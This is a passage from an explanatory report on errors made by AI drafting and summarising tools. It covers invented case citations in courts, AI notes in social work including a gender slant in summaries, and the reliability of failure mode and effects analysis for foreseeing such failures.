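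Most of the steps in the pattern are present. An AI tool produced a false statement, a professional adopted it in an internal record supporting a serious decision about a child, and a superior approved the decision. It is unclear whether he looked at the citation, so he may have reviewed it only nominally or not at all. But in the judges' view the invented case did not change the result, so the false statement did not make the decision worse.

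*CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reported that this was the second such error by the CPS to reach the High Court. The first arose in an extradition appeal. On 3 June 2025, the CPS filed a document citing two nonexistent cases, according to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. A junior barrister then repeated the citations in another document, which is an example of reuse. Legal Cheek's *CPS caught using fake AI cases in High Court* (2026) reported that the court had the fake citations when it considered whether to give permission to appeal, but nobody noticed. They were discovered before the full hearing in February 2026.

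Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* reports that the CPS told the judge the real cause was a human failure to verify and that this was an isolated incident. An internal review rated the risk of recurrence as low, according to the Law Gazette. The CPS had admitted the error to the court in a letter dated 3 March 2026. Seven weeks later, the other prosecutor wrote the second invented case, *R v J*, into her record. It was already in the boy's file when the judge in the extradition case ruled in July.

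### Checking by opponents

Litigation gives somebody a reason to look for mistakes. Avianca's lawyers wanted to win, had the list of cases and could search for them. The family doctor who received Rebecca Green's letter had no recording of her appointment and no particular reason to doubt the letter. An invented case is also unusually easy to expose, because if an opponent searches properly and can't find it, it probably doesn't exist. Opponents can't use this kind of search to check an AI summary of a meeting they did not attend.

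This safeguard depends on an opponent with the time and skill to check citations. *GenAI is changing how self-represented parties engage with Canada's courts* (Mach, 2026) reports judges' observations that filings from people without lawyers had become cleaner and longer, and needed more verification. The president of the Law Society of England and Wales complained of a lawyer's three pages becoming "a rambling 60 pages from a commercial AI". If neither side has a lawyer, the judge may be the only person able to check the citations.

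Opponents can also face pressure not to complain. Daily Journal's *Prosecutor accused of AI hallucinations in habeas brief* describes a petition about a public defender in California who had asked a court to punish prosecutors for allegedly citing fabricated authorities. The petition alleges that a prosecutor and her supervisor asked him to withdraw the request, and that the supervisor suggested he might face discipline. The prosecutors denied citing fake cases and said the problem was citation errors.

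Guidance for judges in England and Wales tells them to look out for unfamiliar cases and American spellings as signs of AI-written submissions (Simpson, *Judges given guidance on spotting AI-generated submissions*). Neither sign would expose the problem in the advice letter to the hypothetical tenant, which has no such cases or spellings but presents the lease without the landlord's promise. An opponent would not normally see the letter either, because communications between lawyers and clients are confidential.

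Clients also use AI privately. One Canadian lawyer told meadowlakeNOW, a Saskatchewan news site, that his firm receives messages written or driven by AI almost every week, and that some clients use it to decide how to proceed. If a client drops a good claim because an AI tool described it wrongly, there may be no filing to check and no judgment for Lee to add to his tracker.

The known legal cases are a poor guide to which errors are most common. In the medical studies that counted both, omissions outnumbered fabrications, but the British tracker collects false citations, which are mostly fabrications. This difference probably depends more on which errors outsiders can find than on which errors the tools make.

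Court cases can't show how often a legal summarising tool makes errors, for the same reason and because nobody counts the accurate summaries. A law firm would have to measure the error rate on its own meeting notes.

An error in a private summary could enter a court case through a witness statement. In October 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil courts in England and Wales, recommended that witnesses of fact declare that no AI tool generated or influenced the substance of their statements. The declaration could miss the influence of an AI scribe, because if a solicitor drafts a statement from AI notes of a meeting, the witness may sign in good faith without knowing that AI shaped it.

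### Summaries in judges' chambers

A judge's use of AI summaries is even harder for outsiders to check. The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees federally appointed judges, published AI guidelines on 20 October 2026. *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* (Mach, 2026) reports that the guidelines encourage judges to use AI within limits, and that an appendix gives examples of appropriate, high-risk and inappropriate uses. Under the guidelines, courts should be open about which tools they use and how they oversee them, but individual judges will not usually have to disclose their use of AI, just as they do not disclose help from a law clerk or a spelling checker.

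The comparison with law clerks is partly convincing, because judges have long read clerks' memos that the parties never see. But a party who doesn't know that a judge relied on a summary can't ask anyone to compare it with the evidence. Amy Salyzyn, a Canadian legal ethics scholar, took up the subject a week later in *Summarize This?* (2026), which credits the council with "ongoing thoughtful engagement" before examining one feature of the guidelines.

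Courts have drawn the line in different places:

- The Supreme Court of Victoria, in Australia, lets judges use approved tools for summaries and chronologies, but these do not replace reading or hearing the evidence, according to Digital Watch's *Practice Note on AI issued by Australia's Supreme Court of Victoria*.
- Quebec's courts let judges use AI to revise their own text and to locate information in specified sources. They forbid its use for analysing facts or assessing evidence, as Kyla Lee (2026), in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*, explains. La Presse had earlier reported that a Quebec judge's decision cited fake case law.
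- One Canadian court lets law clerks use the AI case summaries on CanLII, a legal database, to find their way around a case but not as something to cite, according to Canadian Lawyer.

Victoria's rule prevents a judge from deciding a case on the summary alone, which removes an important support condition, but it may not be enough. In the experiment with the red car, a misleading summary distorted people's memory of what they had watched. A judge who follows the rule but reads an AI summary of testimony two days after hearing it is in much the same position. Quebec's ban on analysing facts would probably rule out many such summaries, because a tool that condenses testimony has to select which facts matter.

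Errors by judges also do more damage. In Georgia, an appeal court overturned a divorce decree after finding that the trial judge's order relied on fake case law. The fake cases had passed review and become part of a binding decision, which the couple needed an appeal to undo. An appeal court can look up the cases cited in an order, but it would have more trouble noticing that the judge had forgotten testimony that a summary left out.

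### Why warnings did not stop the failures

Lawyers had been receiving warnings for nearly three years by the time the prosecutor cited *R v J*. Alberta's courts issued a notice about AI in October 2023. According to JD Supra, the judge in *Zhang v Chen*, an early Canadian case, made a lawyer pay for the extra work her invented citations had caused and ordered her to review all her files before the court. In the High Court's *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), two senior judges set out lawyers' duty to check their research, including work done by other people. They also warned that lawyers could face prosecution, according to AP's *UK judge warns of risk to justice*. The CPS had filed its first invented citations three days before that warning, but the second case came more than ten months after it.

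Many people who needed the warnings may never have received them. A notice to the legal profession is unlikely to reach someone preparing their own employment claim. Even people who look for rules may not find any, since two-thirds of Canadian courts and tribunals have no AI policy, according to Law360 Canada.

Other lawyers knew they should check but did not. Mondaq's *Artificial intelligence in the courtroom* reports that the lawyer in *Reddy v Saroya* said he had been ill, busy and working over the holidays. A warning gives such a lawyer another task but no more time. The Alberta court recognised this when it said that lawyers must plan time for verification, a point Hamilton emphasises in a commentary on the case.

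Some lawyers may not have realised that they were relying on AI. The solicitor in the Qatar case had research from his client, and the Alberta lawyer had a draft from a contractor. Before the *R v J* error, the CPS required a person to check AI output, according to Закон і Бізнес. Such a rule is easy to overlook when AI text appears among ordinary search results.

Warnings may have had an effect even though the failures continued, because AI use has grown. Suppose people file 1,000 AI-assisted documents in one year and 2% of them, or 20, contain an invented case. If warnings halve the rate to 1% while the number of documents grows to 10,000, there will be 100 documents with invented cases. That is five times as many, but without the warnings there would have been 200. The court record shows that warnings were not enough to stop the failures, but we can't tell from it whether they had any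 effect.

Making the check easier is a more promising remedy. After the second error, the CPS told its staff to cite case law only from reliable legal sources. A prosecutor who takes every citation from an official database is very unlikely to cite a case that doesn't exist, however tired or trusting she is. Software can also look up every citation in a document before anyone files it. A law firm that did both could remove most invented cases from its filings. It could still send the tenant a letter that omits the landlord's promise, because no legal database contains what the tenant told her lawyer.

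## Testing the pattern in social work

Social workers use AI much as doctors do, to turn a conversation into a record, so the failure pattern should fit their work better than it fits searching for legal cases. An invented sentence in one of these records could mislead anyone who later reads it. A council (the local authority responsible for social care) uses an assessment to decide what help someone needs and what it will pay for. Notes of home visits can become evidence when a court decides whether a child stays with their parents. The next social worker reads the file to get to know the family, and the child may ask to see it decades later.

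*What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that social workers spend at least 68% of their time on text, including notes, forms and emails. Parker estimates that they spend about 20% of the week face to face with the people they help. A tool that drafts the notes is therefore very attractive.

### What social workers reported

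The Ada Lovelace Institute published its study of these tools in February 2026. Its researchers did 39 interviews and covered 17 councils in England and Scotland. Most interviewees were social workers who had used the tools, and the others included council managers and experts from industry and universities. The interviews ran from spring to autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an advice organisation for adult social care. Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, presented the findings in *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a webinar held by CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care.

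Most interviewees said the tools saved time, but the amounts varied widely. Some had halved the time they spent producing documents, while others occasionally saved two or three minutes. A few saved no time because they checked every line. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* quotes one who no longer worked at weekends or late at night, and another who said, "I can't imagine doing my job without it."

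Even the enthusiasts had seen errors, the most serious of which was the invented report of suicidal ideation. This was a near miss, because the social worker deleted it before the note reached the council's system. CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page from a Christian campaign group, states that such false warnings have appeared in official records. If CARE means the same episode, the near miss was misreported as an incident, and a forecaster who relied on secondary accounts would count a harm that the social worker had prevented.

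Other errors did get through. One social worker said that nobody had "really proofread" a colleague's conversation before it went onto a child's file. Such files contained wrong names or somebody talking about their cat. Another interviewee said AI transcripts often included "gibberish". In Bruff's example of irrelevant content, a document mentioned the weather or a pet when the important subject was a child's distress at her parents' arguments. A reader could miss the arguments among the small talk, even though the tool recorded both.

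Some drafts were accurate but disrespectful. One social worker called the way her tool referred to children "horrific" and spent a lot of time rewriting it. Disrespectful wording is hard to classify as fabrication, omission or distortion, because every fact may be correct. The wording can still affect how the next social worker sees the child, and how the child feels when reading the file as an adult.

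The researchers also found little agreement about what a check should involve. Some social workers skimmed the draft for two minutes, looking for glaring errors, and pasted it into the council's system. Others compared it line by line with what they remembered. Nobody said that errors were getting into their own records, but several had seen possible AI errors in colleagues' work. If these errors are as common as they fear, some of them must be missing errors in their own records. People don't know about the errors they miss, so a manager learns very little by asking them how well they check.

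### What interviews can and cannot establish

Interviews are good evidence that a failure happens, and often of how. They can also reveal conditions a forecaster might not have thought of. For example, recordings made in hospitals, or in large families where people shout over each other, tend to produce poor output. Some social workers dictate notes in the car between visits, so the tool summarises their recollection instead of the conversation, and comparing the draft with the recording would not show what they forgot.

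In *Family justice “at risk from AI transcription tools”* (Hilborne, 2026), Ellen Lefley of the legal charity JUSTICE attributes some of the inventions to language models filling in gaps where the audio is poor or contains long silences. This makes both plausible text and fabrication more likely. If she is right, social work could be a harder setting than an ordinary clinic, because people often fall silent when they talk about abuse or grief. Nobody seems to have tested whether the error rate rises in such conversations.

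The interviews can't show how often errors occur. Suppose, using hypothetical figures, that 30 interviewees had each produced 200 AI notes and that only one invention was remembered. One invention in 6,000 notes would suggest that serious errors are rare, but there could have been 60, with 59 going unnoticed. Most councils have measured efficiency instead of errors, and Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* reports the Institute's view that current evaluation is "limited and light-touch". One social worker said the team usually talked about how much time the tool had saved, rather than about quality.

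### What happens to the time saved

Social workers also told the Institute that they listened better when they didn't have to take notes. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work in Dumfries and Galloway, a large rural area of Scotland, told the CELCIS webinar that manual note-taking had taken up 30% to 40% of some complex meetings. In his council's pilot, staff saved up to nine hours a week. He also thinks the records have improved. His own notes became shorter and less informative as he gained experience and had less time, whereas a transcript can supply a child's exact words.

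A fair forecast would compare AI notes with notes like those. Parker accepts that the tools, used responsibly, may do as well as a stretched social worker or better. But none of these studies counted the errors in notes that social workers wrote themselves, so social work has no equivalent of the comparison with doctors' own summaries. It is therefore unknown how much harm the tools add, and they could reduce it.

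Much depends on whether employers let social workers spend the time AI saves on checking its work. The Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) reports that in a pilot in Swindon, writing up an assessment took 1.5 hours instead of four. A social worker could check thoroughly by replaying a whole 30-minute conversation and still finish two hours earlier than before.

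The same pilot cut the average assessment conversation from 1.5 hours to 30 minutes. That conversation is itself time with the person, although the department presents the results as more time for care. Fewer pauses for note-taking may explain part of the reduction, but even if pauses had taken up 40% of the old conversation, removing them would have left 54 minutes. Some of the other 24 minutes cut may have been repetition, and some may have been things the council needed to hear, which would then be missing from the summary.

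Employers can also use the time for more cases. One manager in the Institute's study wanted to test whether staff could go from one home visit a day to two. Bruff described junior managers who set weekly targets for how many people to see, and social workers in one area who cleared more cases but worked as many hours as before. *Worcestershire council eyes AI as 22 social care roles face axe* (Eichler, November 2026) reported that an AI tool could help to replace more than 20 jobs that the county council was cutting. A forecaster who measured checking during a well-supported pilot and applied the result to such a council would probably be too optimistic.

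Morgan, by contrast, told his council's staff from the start that the tool was not for saving money, and he made training compulsory but use voluntary. The council trained 1,100 people, of whom about 300 use the tool regularly. The person responsible for each note has to edit it, and first-line managers carry out further checks. The tool can't write directly into the records system, so somebody has to copy the text across, and Morgan says he would stop using it if that changed. Other councils have considered automating this step, which would save a minute or two per note but remove the only point at which a person has to handle the text before it becomes a record.

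### Who answers for an error

In *Generative AI and Social Work* (2025), the British Association of Social Workers (BASW), the professional body, tells social workers that accountability for using AI output "ultimately sits with you". BASW says employers should provide training and clear guidance, and should not expect anyone to use a tool without them. It also says a social worker's liability increases if they use AI on a private device, or on a work device without specific permission, and an error follows. BASW's magazine later reported the Institute's warning that inaccuracies could bring "professional or legal repercussions" for social workers.

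The rule on unapproved tools could affect many people. Luke Geoghegan, the BASW's head of policy, told Social Care Today (2025) that nobody knows how many social workers use AI informally, for example by reading the AI answer above their search results or asking ChatGPT to write a report. According to slides by Blackmore (2026), 86% of social workers who graduated in the past five years received no specific preparation for using AI in practice.

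Holding one person responsible gives that person a strong reason to read the draft, but the same responsibility did not stop lawyers from signing filings with invented citations. Liability can also discourage people from reporting errors. A social worker who finds an invented sentence in a note they approved last month can correct it quietly or tell a manager and risk an investigation. If social workers correct these errors quietly, the council won't learn that its tool makes them.

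Social Work England, the regulator, has not decided how far to intervene. At a 2026 summit, participants discussed with it whether guidance could prevent AI problems from becoming fitness to practise cases, in which social workers could lose their registration. Some worried that detailed rules would soon be out of date and would weaken the principle that social workers are responsible for their own use of AI.

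The government published its first national guidance on AI in children's and adults' social care on 20 November 2026. It is non-statutory and applies only to England, according to the Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026). When the guidance was announced, Isabelle Trowler, the chief social worker for children, said that organisations must take responsibility for governing these tools. This places more responsibility on the employer than the BASW's wording does. If a council buys a tool, doubles caseloads and leaves two minutes for each check, it bears much of the responsibility for the resulting errors, whoever approved the note.

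### How carers view a human check

Meers and colleagues tested whether a social worker's check of an AI summary affects how fair people think an assessment is. They recruited 1,127 carers in England and analysed answers from the 1,102 who passed an attention check. Each carer read one of three randomly assigned versions of an account of Alex, who has mobility problems and becomes tearful during an hour-long assessment at home. In the first, the social worker typed notes. In the second, an AI tool wrote a summary, which the social worker reviewed and corrected where necessary. In the third, the social worker used the AI summary without checking it against the recording.

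The table gives the percentage of carers who agreed with each statement minus the percentage who disagreed.

| The process... | Typed notes | AI, checked | AI, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave enough information for a fair decision | 38.6 | 42.9 | −14.2 |
| Was transparent | 35.4 | 41.1 | −20.0 |
| Dealt with Alex as an individual rather than a case | 52.8 | 27.3 | −17.2 |
| Respected Alex's privacy and confidentiality | 52.5 | 15.3 | −2.8 |
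| Gave Alex sufficient control | 18.1 | 5.6 | −43.7 |

Carers rated the checked AI summary about as highly as typed notes for information and transparency, but lower for privacy and for treating Alex as a person. They rated the unchecked summary much lower than the checked one on nearly every measure. The sample was not representative of the public, but half the carers looked after someone who had been through a needs assessment, so many of them knew the process.

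The experiment measured impressions of fairness, not accuracy. Carers in the second group read that the social worker had made sure the summary was right, which describes an effective review. Nobody read about a social worker who skimmed the summary for two minutes and missed an error. The person being assessed can't tell these checks apart, because they hear only that a professional has reviewed the notes. A council could therefore gain most of the public trust that checking brings even if its checks catch few errors.

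### A slant that no single record reveals

A tool can also be unfair without making an identifiable error in any particular record. Rickman (2025), a researcher at the London School of Economics, tested this in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*. Rickman took the care records of 617 older people from a London council and created versions that differed only in gender. Language models then summarised both versions, so any consistent difference had to come from the change of gender. Local Government Lawyer reports a total of 29,616 pairs of summaries, or 48 for each person.

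LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025) reports that Google's Gemma used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" significantly more often for men, and was more likely to omit similar needs in women or describe them in milder terms. Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women’s health care* gives an example in which an 84-year-old man was described as having a "complex medical history" and "poor mobility", while a woman with the same notes was described as "independent" despite her limitations. Meta's Llama 3 did not show this pattern.

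Both models date from 2024, and Google replied that it had since updated Gemma. The study tested general models rather than the products that councils buy, and it didn't follow the summaries to decisions about care, so it can't show whether any woman received less help. It does show that two tools can look equally capable to a council while only one treats men and women differently.

Checking each summary carefully would not solve the problem. Suppose a tool describes mobility as "poor" for 70% of men and 60% of women with identical needs (the figures are invented). A social worker reads that Mrs Khan "manages at home with some difficulty". The statement is true, so she approves it. She would notice the problem only if she knew that the tool would have written "poor mobility" about a man with the same needs, but she never sees that summary.

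Comparing cases wouldn't help her much either. If she has ten men and ten women with these needs, she should expect to see "poor" in about seven of the men's summaries and six of the women's. By chance, about 40% of social workers with such a caseload would see the word at least as often for women as for men. Someone would need roughly 350 summaries for men and 350 for women to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap statistically. Even then, the men and women on a real caseload have different needs, so a difference in wording might be justified.

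Yet across 1,000 women, the tool would describe about 100 fewer as having poor mobility than if they had been men. If the council uses the summaries to allocate care, some of these women could receive less. The formula for harmful decisions doesn't capture this well, because it starts by counting summaries with a material error, and the sentence about Mrs Khan would not count as one. A council can instead copy Rickman's method by swapping the gender in a few hundred old records, running both versions through its tool and comparing the results. Whoever buys the tool would have to do this, since an individual social worker has neither the records nor the time.

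### Whether the person described can correct the record

The person described in a record is often the best judge of whether they said something. Many of the carers who commented in the survey wanted the person assessed to receive the summary and be able to correct it. The BASW's guidance notes that people already have a right to see information recorded about them, subject to legal limits. But this right helps only people who know or suspect that something is wrong. Rebecca Green found the mention of mushrooms because she read a letter about herself, and someone who never asks for their file has no chance to spot a mistake in it.

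The error may also be hard to prove. Some tools delete the audio within 30 days as standard, according to a blog post by Lefley that Hilborne quotes. Dumfries and Galloway allows up to 90 days. A care case can last longer than that, and an adult who reads their childhood file will be years too late. In Lefley's example, a council relies on a parent's suicidal thoughts as evidence that a case meets the legal threshold for care proceedings, and the parent replies, "I didn't say that." Without the recording, the court has to choose between the parent's memory and a professional's record. The social worker may honestly support the record, especially if reading the draft changed what they remember.

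Deleting recordings can also harm social workers. Lefley warns that a parent could falsely claim that an accurate record is wrong, knowing that no recording exists to disprove it. Keeping all the audio would solve both problems, but councils would then hold thousands of hours of families' private conversations. JUSTICE wants judges, social workers, regulators and people with experience of care to work out the standard together. In the meantime, a council could send people the summary before deleting the recording, and keep the recording longer if they dispute the summary.

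This safeguard would be weakest for the people who most need it. Morgan said that children may go along with being recorded because adults have power over them, and they may be reluctant to correct an adult's account for the same reason. Adults who have dementia or are in crisis may also find it hard to correct an account. The safeguard would also fail to correct the slant, because Mrs Khan would read that she manages with some difficulty and agree.

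### What clinical evidence would have predicted

Someone who had read only the medical studies could have made the predictions below about social work. As with the predictions from *Mata v. Avianca*, nobody wrote these down in advance.

| Prediction | Result | Evidence from social work |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts will contain invented content | Borne out | The false report of suicidal ideation |
| Staff will approve some drafts that contain errors | Borne out | Wrong names on a child's file |
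| Badly chosen templates will lead to bad notes | Borne out | Morgan's "general meeting" template includes the weather and football |
| About one draft in ten will contain a fabrication | Unmeasured | No count of errors in filed notes |
| Omissions will outnumber fabrications | Unmeasured | Interviewees mostly described content that should not have been there |
| Reviewers will miss familiar details more often than surprising additions | Unmeasured | A few anecdotes fit, but nobody has counted |
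| Edited AI drafts will be at least as good as notes staff write alone | Unmeasured | No comparison of the two |
| Uncorrected errors will make decisions worse | Unmeasured | No study followed records through to decisions |
| A careful reviewer with the source could find every serious problem | Contradicted | The gender slant in Gemma's summaries |

The three successful predictions all concern what can happen or how it happens. None of the predictions about frequency or consequences has been settled, so the clinical figures could be right, too high or too low for social work.

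The hit rate is easier to estimate by counting kinds of failure. The social work evidence contains at least five: invented content, wrong names, irrelevant material, disrespectful language and the gender slant. The clinical studies had already counted invented content, and Taylor and colleagues' category of wrongly included or attributed content roughly covers wrong names and irrelevant material. That gives three out of five, or 60%, though grouping the failures differently would change the figure.

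Both misses concern how a summary describes a person, whereas the clinical studies mainly checked whether the facts in a summary were right and complete. Hospitals may have the same problems without having looked for them. Since patients' records also describe pain, mobility and how well people cope, a hospital could take social work as the source field and run the gender swap on its own summaries.

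## Failure mode and effects analysis and how much it foresees

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team writes down its predictions before anything goes wrong, which nobody did for the clinical predictions about social work. The team goes through a process step by step, lists the ways each step can fail, and scores each possible failure to decide which to deal with first.

The method began in American military reliability engineering. Barsalou (2024), in *75 Years of FMEAs*, dates it to 1949 but notes that writers disagree about the year and the organisation that invented it. Some credit Ford with creating it in 1977, although Ford and Toyota were using it before then. Early users mostly wanted to know which parts of a machine would fail. NASA's *Procedure for Failure Mode, Effects, and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1966) gave engineers on the Apollo programme a way to find the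 hardware that contributed most to unreliability and to crew safety problems. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) replaced two narrower military standards from the 1970s.

Hospitals began using FMEA in the early 1990s, according to *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012). In 2001 the US Veterans Administration's patient safety centre designed a version for healthcare, and *Healthcare FMEA in the Veterans Health Administration* (PSQH, 2009) refers to hundreds of analyses since then. *Healthcare Application of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, a review of 163 articles, found that studies listed about 63 failure modes on average, though one listed only 1 and another listed 388.

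### The steps

A hospital team usually works in five steps:

1. Choose a process, normally a risky one.
2. Assemble people from the different professions that take part in it.
3. Draw the process as a flowchart and list how each step can fail, why, and with what effect.
4. Score each failure mode for severity, probability and detectability, usually from 1 to 10.
5. Recommend changes and decide how to measure whether they worked.

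A high detectability score means that people are unlikely to notice the failure, so 10 is the worst score on all three scales. The team then calculates a risk priority number (RPN):

**RPN = severity × probability × detectability**

A failure with scores of 8, 5 and 4 has an RPN of 160. The highest possible RPN is 1,000, and teams normally start with the highest-scoring failures.

### Moving a worksheet from a clinic to a council

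Suppose a clinic has done an FMEA of its AI scribe, and a council wants to reuse the results for its social workers. The worksheet below has three failure modes. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of scribe technology, includes all three among the problems that evaluators have found. The scores are invented and appear in the order severity, probability, detectability.

| Failure mode | Clinic's example | Clinic's RPN | Council's example | Council's RPN |
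|---|---|---|---|---|
| The draft omits something important | An allergy that the patient mentioned once | 8 × 5 × 4 = 160 | A child's remark that she is afraid to go home | 9 × 5 × 8 = 360 |
| The draft attributes words to the wrong speaker | A wife's medicine, listed as her husband's | 6 × 3 × 3 = 54 | An uncle's threat, attributed to the father | 9 × 7 × 6 = 378 |
| The draft contains something nobody said | A physical examination that did not happen | 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 | A parent's suicidal thoughts | 9 × 4 × 3 = 108 |

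The severity scores have to change because the records are used to make different decisions. The council might leave a child in danger or take her from a safe home, neither of which the clinic had to consider.

The probability of confusing two speakers rises because a family of five may talk over one another, whereas most consultations involve two or three people. The other two probabilities stay the same because the software is the same, but the council should treat them as guesses until somebody compares a sample of its drafts with the recordings.

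Detectability depends on who can notice the error. An error about allergies may be caught because the clinic's form has a box for them and a pharmacist may ask about them, but a manager reading an assessment has no reason to suspect that the child said something different from what it records. An invented report of suicidal thoughts is easier to catch because it would probably startle a social worker who had been in the room.

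The council now ranks speaker confusion as its highest priority, although the clinic ranked it lowest. Rankings have also differed between hospitals using the same technique. In *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)*, staff at two institutions scored the risks of a radiation treatment. A corrupted spreadsheet for calculating treatment times ranked first at one institution and fifteenth at the other. Staff at the second institution thought the error was much easier to detect, and they checked the manual calculation twice and measured the dose each patient received. If two radiotherapy departments can disagree this much, a council has little reason to trust a clinic's scores.

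The council would also delete some rows. *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* includes discharge letters among the documents that scribes can produce, and social workers don't discharge anyone from hospital. Other rows would have to come from local staff:

- A social worker dictates notes in the car after a visit and forgets something important.
- A social worker who has visited two siblings pastes a draft into the wrong child's file.
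- The council deletes the recording before the parents first see the assessment.

No one could have expected the clinic's team to know how social workers spend the drive between visits or how long the council keeps audio. A council that starts from the clinic's sheet may also stop after rescoring the existing rows. Two dialysis teams avoided this in *Risk assessment of failure during transitioning from in-centre to home haemodialysis*. A London hospital had decades of experience with home dialysis, and one in Singapore was about to start. They did their analyses independently before adjusting them together. A council could likewise make its own list before reading the clinic's.

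### Why the risk priority number misleads

The scores are ordinal, meaning they show order but not distance. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. Multiplying the scores treats them as measurements, so the result depends on the arbitrary choice of numbers used as labels.

In the council's worksheet, speaker confusion ranks first with an RPN of 378 and omission second with 360. If the team had given omissions a probability of 6 instead of 5, the order of the probabilities would be the same, since speaker confusion has a 7. But the RPN for omissions would rise to 9 × 6 × 8 = 432, putting them first.

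People scoring the same failure can disagree by much more than one point. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, staff at a British radiotherapy centre separately scored 34 failure modes. For half of them, scores on at least one of the three scales varied by more than five points. Ashley and Armitage (2010), in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, found that different ways of combining a team's scores can also produce different priorities.

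Shebl and colleagues set out further problems, drawing on work by the engineer John Bowles. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur. No multiple of 11 can, for example, because 11 is prime and no score is higher than 10. The gaps between the possible values are also uneven. The four lowest are 1, 2, 3 and 4, while the four highest are 800, 810, 900 and 1,000. Lowering just one score from 10 to 9 can take the result from 1,000 to 900, which looks like a large improvement.

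Very different risks can have the same risk priority number (RPN). Scores for severity, occurrence and detection can combine in 24 ways to give an RPN of 60. One is a failure that could kill someone but that staff will certainly notice (10 × 6 × 1), and another is a trivial failure that nobody will notice (1 × 6 × 10). Most managers would want to treat these differently.

Small changes can also have perverse effects:

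| | Severity | Probability | Detectability | RPN | RPN if severity rises by one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor but frequent failure | 3 | 8 | 8 | 192 | 256 |
| Serious but infrequent failure | 8 | 3 | 8 | 192 | 216 |

The two failures start with the same score. If each becomes one point more severe, the minor failure gains 64 points and the serious one gains 24, so the team would deal with the minor failure first. The extra point of severity adds more to the minor failure's score only because it is multiplied by a higher probability.

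The Veterans Administration's version uses four-point scales and considers detectability separately, through a decision tree. Shebl and colleagues didn't test it, but they expect it to share at least some of these problems. A newer scheme called AP puts more weight on severity. *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA* (2026) compared it with the RPN on the same radiotherapy process, and both ranked the same failures highest. That is some reassurance about the top of the list, but both schemes used the same scores, so they were likely to agree, and neither can correct scores that are wrong.

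### How many failures the teams had listed

Two studies allow a rough estimate of FMEA's hit rate, the share of failures that a team had listed beforehand. Shebl and colleagues recruited teams at two large hospitals in the same English NHS trust. Each team analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics that can damage the kidneys if the dose is wrong. The researchers then searched the trust's database for incidents involving the drugs and found 22 within the scope of the analysis.

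The teams had listed the type of failure that occurred in 13 of the 22 incidents (59%). Of the nine they missed, seven were omitted doses and two were prescriptions for the wrong route into the body. Neither team had listed omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, so a hospital that relied on these lists would have prepared for many unusual mistakes but not for a nurse failing to give the drug.

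The teams' scores also matched the incident reports poorly. The teams expected most of their listed failures to happen at least once a month, while the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. The teams usually scored severity between 5 and 7, but the reported incidents had caused minor harm or none. Some of this difference is reasonable, since the teams were scoring the harm an error could cause rather than the harm it had caused.

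The second study, *Validating FMEA output against incident learning data* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2015), examined the planning of a precise form of radiotherapy. Doctors, physicists and technical staff listed 63 failure modes. The department's reporting system had recorded 33 relevant near misses in two and a half years, and the list included 20 of them, or about 61%.

Yang and colleagues report that FMEA missed 17% of failures. They divided the 13 missed failures by 76, the number that appeared on the team's list, in the database, or in both. But 43 of those 76 were only on the team's list, so the team could not have missed them. Of the 33 failures reported in the database, the team missed 13, or 39%. Dividing by 76 would also let a team lower its miss rate by listing more failures, whether or not any of them ever happened.

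The missed failures were less severe than the ones on the list, and all ranked in the lower half by RPN. This result is more favorable to FMEA than the antibiotic study's, although the severity scores came from the same method. The 43 unmatched entries may include false alarms, but some may have happened without being reported, and others may be rare but serious enough to justify the warning.

The 59% and 61% measure different things. Yang and colleagues count every near miss as a separate failure. The antibiotic figure is based on incidents, so the single oversight about omitted doses counts seven times. If the 13 incidents that the teams had foreseen were of eight kinds, for example, the hit rate by kind would be eight out of ten. With only 22 incidents, chance alone could also easily move the antibiotic figure to 40% or 75%.

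Incident reports are a poor measure of what goes wrong. Shebl and colleagues cite a comparison in which reporting systems picked up only about 6% of the adverse events that researchers found in patients' records. Another study found that staff spontaneously reported 1% of prescribing errors. If the trust's staff reported 6% of incidents, the 22 reports would represent about 370 incidents, and the teams might have foreseen far more or far less than 59% of the rest. Omitted doses may be so prominent in the reports partly because they can leave a gap on the drug chart, which is easy to spot.

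The antibiotic incidents dated from January 2006 to January 2009, and the researchers recruited the teams in 2009. Yang and colleagues also used historical reports. Both studies therefore tested whether people could list failures that had already happened in their own workplace, and some participants may have remembered the incidents. A team predicting the effects of a new AI scribe would have no such memories, so 60% may be too high an estimate for that team.

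Neither study moved a list from one field to another. The teams worked on familiar drugs, machines and procedures, and still missed about two in five of the reported events. A council that borrowed a hospital's list would probably miss more, because the list would be based on less relevant knowledge. But outsiders sometimes write down what insiders take for granted, and another hospital's list might well have included omitted doses. A borrowed list could therefore be a useful addition to the council's own, though it would be a poor substitute.

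### Two teams, two lists

The researchers also compared the two antibiotic teams to check whether FMEA gives the same results when repeated. They published this reliability study in 2009, and *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)* (Shebl, 2010) describes it in detail. The teams analysed the same process under the same leader and rules. Each listed 50 failures, but only 17 were on both lists.

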